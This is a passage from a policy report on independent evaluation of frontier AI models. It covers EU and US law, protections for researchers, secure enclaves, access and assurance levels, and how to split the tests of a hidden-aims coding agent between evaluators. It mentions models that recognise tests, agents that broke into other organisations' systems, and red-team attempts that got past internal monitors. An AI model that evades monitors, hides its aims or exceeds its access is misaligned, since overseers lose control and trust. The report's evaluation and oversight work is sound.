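The other exception applies if a developer searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Appendix 3.5 has no separate rule for cases where qualified evaluators exist but reject the developer's terms on publication.

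The timing of the Code's requirements leaves a larger gap. Developers must complete the full assessment, including the part done by outside evaluators, before they put a model on the market. Earlier in a model's life, they may use lighter tests that don't have to meet Appendix 3. OpenAI never planned to sell the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so the Code might never have required an outside evaluation of it.

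Neither appendix gives evaluators a right to publish. Signatories report to the European Commission's AI Office, which has its own confidentiality duties. The Code may therefore do more to inform the regulator than to raise r, the chance that a finding reaches the public.

### What the AI Office has enforced

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand access for itself. Christoph explains its powers in order of severity. Under Article 91 of the Act, the office can demand documents. If these are insufficient, or if its panel of scientists warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require access through an API or other means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August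 covers the technical means of access and the selection of experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Christoph puts the maximum fine for refusing access at 1%, but Article 101 of the Act applies the 3% limit to refusals too. At that limit, Alphabet, Google's parent company, could be fined more than €9 billion for refusing an evaluation.

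The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of the most powerful models extra questions, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that more than 30 companies received requests. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the requests covered "external evaluation", security and how developers monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, cites a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient.

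In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information, including about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter that urged the EU to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. Its signatories pointed out that the strictest duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. All the enforcement steps made public by early December were requests for information. The new powers were then only four months old, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes dialogue with developers as its preferred first tool.

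The power to demand access could be weaker than it looks. According to Constantin, lawyers told reporters that the Act does not cover testing because it exempts research. If they are right, the office may have little authority over a model that a company is still testing internally, and both companies' incidents began during internal testing. The Commission's investigation therefore partly tests whether the law covers the situations in which compulsory access would help most.

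The office is also short of staff. Of its 140 staff, 40 were working on AI safety before the powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. They also suggested copying Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays well above normal government salaries and has hired from the leading developers. Even with full access to a model, a regulator won't have a high d if few of its staff can examine it.

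### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less of developers. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on a new model must state how far it involved outside evaluators. It could comply by reporting that nobody outside the company had tested the model. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a yearly outside audit.

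SB 53 does help with models that customers never see. Developers must send California summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, and the law protects employees who report such dangers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows the California law closely. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident, but it doesn't require them to give an evaluator access either.

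According to Mills, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to propose a federal law that would make outside testing mandatory, put evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. The law would require Anthropic's competitors to accept the kind of arrangement that Anthropic has made voluntarily with METR. This would help Anthropic commercially, but an honest supporter of embedding evaluators would also want it.

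Anthropic had been less ambitious in private. In October, *Politico* published a confidential bill that the company was circulating in Congress, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite.

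If evaluators don't need a license, a developer can meet its legal duty to test by hiring a weak one. But a licensing body might set requirements that only large consulting firms can afford, which would exclude the small nonprofits that have done much of the best work so far. Under the court test, the government would be unable to act on a serious danger found by an evaluator if the harm looked likely but not imminent.

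### Who picks and pays a compulsory evaluator

A law that requires outside evaluation stops a developer from ending it altogether but not from replacing one evaluator with another, so evaluators would face the threat of losing a client instead of the threat of losing access. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer drops 50% of harsh evaluators and 10% of mild ones each year. If the law made it fill every vacancy, and it filled them at random from a pool that was half harsh, the share of harsh evaluators would still fall from a half to a sixth in the long run.

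The Code has this weakness because signatories appoint their own evaluators. Its three tests of an evaluator's qualifications cover expertise, information security and willingness to protect commercial secrets, but not payment. The AI Office held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

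In an Article 92 evaluation, the Commission chooses the experts, so a developer that disliked their conclusions could not dismiss the experts or refuse to invite them back. The experts might still hope to work for the developer later. They would also depend on the Commission for their next appointment, which could be a problem if the Commission wanted to look tough on American companies or, during trade talks, lenient. But the Commission doesn't sell AI models, so its interests differ from the developer's, and evaluations under one system may reveal mistakes made under the other.

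Compulsion may also reduce cooperation. A developer that invites an evaluator can point out the most interesting transcripts and encourage staff to talk, while one compelled to admit an evaluator can have its lawyers hand over only what the order lists. A legal duty should therefore raise the minimum access an evaluator can expect, but a willing developer may still show it more.

### Protection for researchers who don't ask

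Unaffiliated researchers need a different kind of law or promise, since their main worry is that a company will suspend or sue them for testing its product. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect these testers' accounts from suspension.

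The second promise is harder to keep because a researcher who tries to get instructions for a weapon sends much the same prompts as a criminal, so a developer can't simply stop suspending accounts that send them. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies decide which researchers qualify, and that developers give suspended researchers a proper appeal. Letting outside bodies decide would also take the choice of testers away from the developer, which otherwise has a reason to protect the researchers it likes.

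A year later, Longpre and a larger group turned to what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than ordinary security bugs, and a central body to pass reports to everyone affected. With a central body, researchers would not have to work out whom to tell when the same flaw affects several companies' models.

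Companies have been more willing to pay for reports of flaws than to promise researchers general protection. Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounty programmes that reward people for getting past a model's safeguards. But OpenAI's 2025 bounty for biological dangers put participants' prompts and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. A researcher who joined such a programme would gain permission and possibly money, but lose the freedom to publish, which was her main advantage over an embedded evaluator. In early 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it.

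Governments could require this protection instead of relying on each company to offer it. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety research from a law against breaking digital locks, largely because it concluded that the main obstacle for researchers was not that law but companies' account terms, which an exemption would not have changed.

Even a perfect safe harbour would leave these researchers with black-box access. In the earlier arithmetic, it would keep their r near 1 and might raise d somewhat, because more of them would be willing to test for the most dangerous behaviour.

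### What developers fear losing

Developers have good reasons to be careful about deeper access. Leading models cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train, and a thief who copied the weights would get the model for almost nothing and could remove its safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An evaluator who learned one important algorithmic improvement could therefore save a competitor a lot of money by sharing it, without copying any files. Training data may contain personal information that privacy law forbids a company to share. A detailed account of a model's safeguards would also help people get past them.

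Each additional evaluator also adds a way in for hackers and spies. Suppose, for illustration, that each outside team with deep access added a 1% yearly chance of a serious leak. With ten such teams, the chance would be almost 10%. The risk grows with the number of teams whatever the true figure is, which counts against giving many independent evaluators full access. One industry submission on a draft of the Code objected that unrestricted access, with the time and engineering support to use it, went far beyond existing practice. Bucknall and colleagues, who favour deeper access, warn that a badly designed legal requirement could seriously compromise the security of models.

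Developers also have some motives that deserve less sympathy. Bucknall and colleagues note that a company may hide its training data to avoid copyright claims, or be vague about which version of a model it submitted so that it can sell a different one. A developer can present these motives as security concerns too, and outsiders often can't tell the difference. One way to find out is to offer the developer a method that protects its secrets and see whether it still refuses.

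### Testing a model without taking it

The simplest method is for evaluators to work on the developer's premises and machines. The weights never leave, the company can check bags and block downloads, and evaluators can read records and question staff. However, the company can also watch everything the evaluators do. METR has worked this way at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the method is mature.

A restricted research interface effectively gives evaluators remote white-box access. The developer's server carries out each instruction, such as running a classifier on the model's activations, and returns only the permitted result. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines threats and safeguards for such remote evaluations, including protection for the evaluators.

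Limiting how much data an interface returns can make stealing a model's weights impractical. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the interface returned at most a gigabyte a day, copying the weights would take 1,000 days. The limit would also restrict research. If one layer's activations for one token are 10,000 numbers at two bytes each, a gigabyte holds the activations for only 50,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. But an evaluator who sent her classifier to run on the server would need only one number back per token, and could cover 10,000 times as much text. Such limits protect less well against someone who works out the model's design from a few well-chosen queries.

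Remote access to a model's internals already works for open-weight models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US academic project, hosts large ones and lets researchers read and change their activations. For closed models, Bucknall and colleagues found in 2025 that outside evaluators mostly got about the same access as ordinary customers, plus a few privileges such as higher usage limits. The main obstacles seem to be developers' unwillingness to give deeper access and the cost of building the interface.

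Cryptography could solve the narrower problem of proving that the tested model is the one released to the public. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change if the weights did. When the evaluator sends a question, the developer returns the answer with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that a model with that fingerprint produced it. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. The developer can later prove in the same way that its public product has the same fingerprint. This would have exposed the difference between Meta's ranked and released versions of Llama 4.

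Producing such proofs takes far more computing than running the model. A 2024 method called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers could instead give every version of a model an arbitrary identification number. Outsiders would have to trust the developer to use the numbers honestly, but a developer that gave a false number would be clearly lying rather than just describing the version vaguely.

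### Hiding the questions from the developer

Most of these methods protect only the developer. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the evaluator's privacy must be protected too. They define a privacy problem as a case where the evaluator needs information that the developer wants to withhold, such as activations. The problem is mutual if the developer also needs information about the evaluator's work that the evaluator wants to withhold.

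Test questions usually cause that second overlap. A developer wants to know that evaluators aren't stealing secrets or breaking the agreed rules, and the easiest way to check is to watch what they send, which reveals the questions. ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning benchmark, has a fully private set of problems that its creators didn't want to send through a company's API, so they tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set.

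Knowing how a test is conducted can help someone cheat as much as knowing the questions. Volkswagen's engineers knew the official emissions test well enough to write software that recognised it from details such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars' pollution controls then worked fully only during the test. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system that runs it.

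The Code of Practice forbids signatories from storing or analysing evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without permission. The rule is useful, but evaluators can't easily check that a company follows it. Some developers offer customers a "zero data retention" option, which is also hard to check. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no cryptographic method that could prove an API's operator wasn't keeping logs.

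Secure enclaves are the most promising technical answer. An enclave is a sealed part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The chip can sign a statement of exactly which program it is running. The two sides first agree on a program that asks the model the evaluator's questions and scores the answers. The developer encrypts the weights, the evaluator encrypts the questions, and each releases its key only after checking the chip's signed statement. The program runs inside the enclave and releases only the agreed result, perhaps a single score, so neither side sees the other's secrets.

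Andrew Trask and colleagues demonstrated a version of this in 2024. Their system could run only a benchmark, and the evaluator had to learn the model's architecture, though not its weights. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from earlier enclaves. A more basic limit is the need for both sides to approve each program. Investigators usually decide what to do next after seeing a strange result, and if every new step needs joint approval, the developer regains much of its influence over the questions.

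| Method | How it protects the developer | Whether it hides the questions | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the developer's premises | Weights stay on company machines | No | In use |
| Restricted research interface | Only permitted results leave the server | Only if the developer keeps no logs | In use for open-weight models, rare for closed ones |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Outsiders can check which model answered without seeing it | Not in the proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed | Research, very slow for large models |
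| Secure enclave | Weights stay encrypted outside the chip | Yes | Early demonstrations in 2024 |
| Trusted intermediary | Only the intermediary sees the secrets | Yes | Needs no new technology, but both sides must accept the intermediary |

The intermediary in the last row would be a neutral organisation that sees both the model and the questions and tells each side only what it needs to know. A government institute could do this if both sides trusted it. Bucknall and colleagues expect political difficulty because developers would have to give up some control.

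Secrecy can also weaken the evaluation itself. After METR's predecessor tested an Anthropic model in 2023, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that better access and information could replace much of that help, and that greater independence may be worth having to rediscover a few things the developer already knew. An evaluator could also work openly with the developer on most tests and keep the rest private. An enclave can't stop the model from recognising a test, because the model still has to receive the private questions.

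None of these tools can keep an evaluator from remembering what she reads. An enclave can keep weights encrypted while it runs a benchmark, but an evaluator who investigates why a company ignored a warning has to read its messages and talk to its staff, and she may learn trade secrets in the process. For outside-the-box access, the developer still relies on a confidentiality agreement, and somebody still has to decide what the evaluator may publish.

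## Proposals for combining deep and independent testing

If law and cryptography can't remove the developer from the process, the remaining option is to combine several kinds of evaluator so that each makes up for what the others lack. In the earlier hypothetical example, an unaffiliated researcher and an embedded evaluator together missed fewer problems than either did alone, provided they didn't miss the same ones.

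The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) treats an assessment's scope and independence as separate dimensions. Independence includes whether the developer controls which systems evaluators examine, what they ask and what they disclose. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) sorted hundreds of methods by the same two dimensions and concluded that each trades access for credibility and that none works alone. A plan for a mixed system therefore needs to cover both scope and independence, but the best-known plans are much more detailed about access.

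### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each sets out what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells her about it and how long she has. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Checkpoints, a version not trained to refuse, raw chains of thought, safety filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, how the safeguards work and perform, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
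| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the safety filters' responses | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings used in the product | At least 20 business days | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets, the filters themselves | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

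Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. They argue that it is unlikely to create serious security risks, and that companies can manage the remaining risk with existing tools, such as restricted connections, confidentiality agreements and splitting sensitive work between people. Companies had already provided most of its parts, though not together. OpenAI had offered fine-tuning and token probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had shown British and American government testers the scores from their safety filters. But Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026. Goodfire's pilot at OpenAI has since covered model internals, though mainly as a service to the company.

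The argument for AL2 is good but slightly overstated, since Charnock and colleagues themselves warn that token probabilities can reveal a model's design. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, drew up an Access–Risk Matrix with help from 39 experts, some from frontier labs. A tool like this could help people debate which kinds of deeper access are dangerous instead of whether deeper access is dangerous at all.

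Choosing an access level is hard because the developer has to judge how capable a model is before evaluators have tested it. A model that underperforms on the developer's quick tests could be mistaken for a minor update and get only AL1. A safer rule would start every new model at AL2 and let the developer argue for a lower level.

The levels address shallow testing but do almost nothing about compromised reports. An evaluator could have AL3 access under a contract that lets the developer pick her, pay her and veto what she writes. At most, a report that names its level helps readers judge how much the evaluator could have found.

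### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence an audit deserves using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels cover the company as well as its models, because an audit can be right about the system it examined and still mislead people about the company. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled while a riskier research model runs on the company's servers, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face attack.

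| Level | Length and access | What it can catch | What it can still miss | Cost and readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, raw reasoning, some documents | Dangers that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000; possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, computing records, interviews | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
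| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to every model, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice | Deliberate cheating, even on a small scale | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

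At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. At AAL-2 she repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model she examined is the one in use. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and the proposal envisions using it to verify an agreement between the United States and China. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon.

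METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that real evaluations do not always fit a single level. METR had the time, interviews and internal records that AAL-2 calls for, and it learned more about the company than an AAL-1 label would suggest. But the work falls short of AAL-2 because METR did not test the unreleased models and Anthropic dropped the planned check on how it divided its computing power.

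This scheme deals directly with compromised reports, unlike the access levels. An AAL-1 auditor only has to disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds published terms, cooling-off periods and income from several sources. At AAL-3, somebody other than the company must pay, and an oversight body receives the unredacted report. AAL-4 requires several teams that the company did not choose. Brundage and colleagues also want a body, modelled on the American regulator of accounting firms, that could take away a bad auditor's accreditation.

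The weakness is that the strictest protections apply only at levels nobody can yet reach. There is no technical reason for this. Even a three-week test through an API could be funded and overseen by bodies independent of the company, which would benefit the public immediately. A law that requires an audit without specifying a level could also leave companies free to buy the least demanding kind. Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly audits of large developers, appears to leave the level unspecified.

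### Turning access into evidence

Both schemes grade how much access evaluators have. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) appeared just after the leading companies had promised outsiders access to their operations, and asked how to make sure that the results are useful. Its title sums up the objection that an evaluator can have excellent access and still produce nothing relevant to the question.

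*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests a check that applies to any scientific paper: asking what the researchers actually measured and what claims that supports. Suppose an embedded evaluator checks a random 10,000 of a model's internal work sessions for sabotage and finds none. If her method catches every attempt, she can put the rate below about 3 in 10,000, as with the random prompts earlier. If it catches only half, she can claim no better than about 6 in 10,000. If she doesn't know how often it works, she can't give a figure, however many sessions she is allowed to see.

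Evaluators with better access still need suitable tests. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that many existing evaluation methods suit agents poorly, because agents act on their own over long periods and pursue open-ended goals.

What counts as useful also depends on who is asking. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out what its members, all leading developers, want from outsiders. It lists three purposes:

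- Confirmation: assessors repeat the company's tests or check whether its conclusions follow from them.
- Robustness: assessors apply methods of their own, or try to break the safeguards as an attacker would.
- Supplementation: specialists, such as biologists, design tests that the company lacks the expertise or staff to design itself.

All three can make a model safer. For example, repeating a test may reveal that a reassuring score depended on the exact wording of a prompt. But all three mostly help the company make its own decisions. The Forum says that outside work should complement internal processes, lets developers choose its timing and depth, and wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary". It lists rules for sharing findings as something still to be developed, so an assessor could do everything the Forum describes without telling the public anything.

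The document dates from August 2025, and several of the same companies have promised more since. A year later, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposed the opposite starting point, that evaluators should get whatever they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. The difference matters most for problems nobody expected, because an evaluator can't show that a document is necessary if she doesn't know what is in it.

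### Private evidence or public evidence

Buck Shlegeris calls it evidence-laundering when an evaluator draws conclusions from evidence her readers can't see, as in "based on private facts, things look ok". The alternative is to rely only on evidence that readers can also see. Reporting a number that readers can't check doesn't count as laundering, because they always have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying about a number.

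Anthropic relies mainly on the private approach. It gives evaluators deep enough access to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. This works well against shallow tests but less well against compromised reports, because a reader can't tell whether a private judgment was sound or the evaluator was timid.

Anyone can check the reasoning in an assessment based on public evidence, but the evidence may be thin and often comes from the company being assessed. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) assessed how companies handle outside testing, its evidence on whether Anthropic stores evaluators' prompts included Anthropic's statement that it doesn't, and readers can confirm that Anthropic said this but can't check whether it is true.

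Cotra proposes a compromise in which outside scientists have to trust evaluators not to make up facts, but don't have to trust them on difficult questions of interpretation. In her view, METR's Hugging Face report came fairly close to this, although METR did not share its prompts and code. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed fell further short because Anthropic redacted most of the facts behind the 80% estimate.

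Shlegeris also separates producing facts from analysing them, and doubts that one organisation needs to do both. This suggests a division of labour in which embedded teams publish facts, such as how many attempts a monitor caught, and people with no ties to the developer debate how worrying those facts are. An embedded team's wish to be invited back would then have less effect on the conclusion. It could still affect which facts the team looked for, and the developer could still redact the most important ones.

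The same division applies to comparisons between companies. Shlegeris points out that easy comparisons put pressure on companies to improve, but also discourage them from giving the person making the comparisons access to their secrets. Outsiders who use public evidence have no such access to lose, so they are better placed to rank companies than an evaluator like METR, which avoided inviting comparisons in its Frontier Risk Report.

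### Scoring a developer that refuses

Shlegeris described a dilemma that arises when a company being ranked withholds information. Penalizing the company makes its score less accurate, but scoring it on a best guess rewards secrecy. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored AI companies on safety, at first rated Google poorly on security because Google disclosed little about its security practices. According to Shlegeris, this led some people at Google DeepMind to call the ratings less credible.

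The conflict is smaller than it looks if the rater guesses carefully, because a good guess about silent companies is itself a penalty for silence. Suppose five companies deserve security scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If the rater gives every silent company the average, 50, the two worst gain from staying silent, but the two best gain from disclosing. A rater who expects this should guess 30, the average of the other three. The company that deserves 50 then gains from disclosing too, which lowers the guess to 20. The company that deserves 30 then discloses as well, and only the worst is left, with the 10 it deserves.

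This reasoning fails if companies stay silent for other reasons. If the company that deserves 90 won't describe its security because the description would help attackers, a rater who reasons this way could score it 80 points too low. Readers may not reason this way at all, given how trusting people were about withheld information in the experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors assume the worst only when a company refuses "without adequate justification", as accounting standards already allow, with a fair process for settling disputes. This would avoid penalizing a company that has a real security reason, though someone independent has to judge the reason. A rater without such a process could publish both its best guess and the lower score that the disclosed evidence supports. If the best guess were 60 and the supported score 20, the company could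 raise the second by disclosing more, and it couldn't fairly say that the rater had judged it to deserve a 20.

### Dividing the questions about one model

Suppose a developer has trained a model that its engineers will start using next month as a coding agent, with access to the company's code and computing clusters. The company may never sell the model. Outsiders want to know whether it has hidden aims, how well it can hack, whether it is honest with users, and whether the company's safeguards would contain it.

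Public testers can't access this model and nobody can download it, so only an embedded team can run the tests. But people outside that team can write the questions, show that the methods work and supply the comparisons, which makes it harder for a dependent evaluator to choose easy tests.

| Question | Who leads | What others add | Access needed | What the public should see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
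| Hidden aims | Two embedded teams from different organisations | Open-weight researchers measure how reliable the methods are | AL3 and training records | Each team's evidence, and where the teams disagree |
| Hacking ability | An embedded team | Open-weight researchers run the same tasks on models anyone can download | AL2 | Scores beside those of the open models |
| Honesty towards users | Public testers, who write the questions for an embedded team to run | The embedded team also checks a random sample of staff sessions | AL1 and session records | Error rates, and later a repeat on any released version |
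| Quality of safeguards | An embedded team | Public testers attack the safeguards on released products | Internal monitoring and permission systems | Attempts, successes and dates of fixes |

Embedded teams should test for hidden aims, because prompts alone are least effective on a model that may recognise a test. These teams can also study the training records and watch the model do real work. The evidence will be open to interpretation, so a second team should examine the same records. Companies can arrange this. Anthropic already works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and in October it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

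Researchers who work with open-weight models can't find the aims of the closed model being evaluated, but they can plant aims in other models and count how often a method finds them. A positive result means little unless the method's error rates are known. For example, if one model in twenty has a hidden aim, and a method detects 80% of hidden aims but wrongly flags 10% of models without one, only about 30% of the models it flags will have a hidden aim.

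Hacking ability is easier to measure, and the result is harder to slant because it is mostly a score. The embedded team needs AL2 to fine-tune away refusals and measure the most the model can do. The best open models lag too far behind for open-weight research to take the lead, but it can give readers a reference point for the score. Readers who learn that the model solved twice as many tasks as Kimi K3.1 Pro can run Kimi on the tasks that the team publishes. The score also reveals little about how the company built the model, which would weaken any case for redacting it.

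A government institute could run the hacking tests instead, which would help if the tests required classified knowledge. But the White House's request to CAISSI, reported by PBS News, suggests that such an institute would depend on the government.

Public testers would handle honesty because ordinary users are the people a model might mislead, and because testers outside the company think of cases that invited specialists don't, as the Spanish-language election tests showed. The public testers would give the embedded team a sealed set of questions shortly before the test, so that neither the developer nor the team could avoid awkward subjects. Because the model's first users are engineers, the team also needs to check whether the model reported truthfully on its work, for example whether it disclosed that a test had failed. If the company later releases the model, public testers can ask it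 similar questions. A much worse result would suggest that the model had changed, that it had recognised the first test or that the first report was too favourable.

Safeguard testing goes back to an embedded team because this model's safeguards are mainly internal monitors and limits on what agents may do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded work start with monitoring, permissions and alignment. Testing the safeguards requires someone to play a misbehaving agent on the company's own systems, as a METR researcher did at Anthropic. Research on open-weight models helps least with this testing because safeguards differ so much between companies.

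The company's best argument for secrecy concerns gaps in its safeguards, because describing a gap before it is fixed would help an attacker, and perhaps a future model trained on the description. The team could immediately publish that, say, 12 of 40 attempts got past the monitors, and describe how the successful attempts worked once the company has fixed the gaps. If the company let the team test hacking ability but refused access to the monitors, the report should leave the safeguards result blank and give the company's reason beside it, because a low hacking score doesn't show that anyone would notice an attack.
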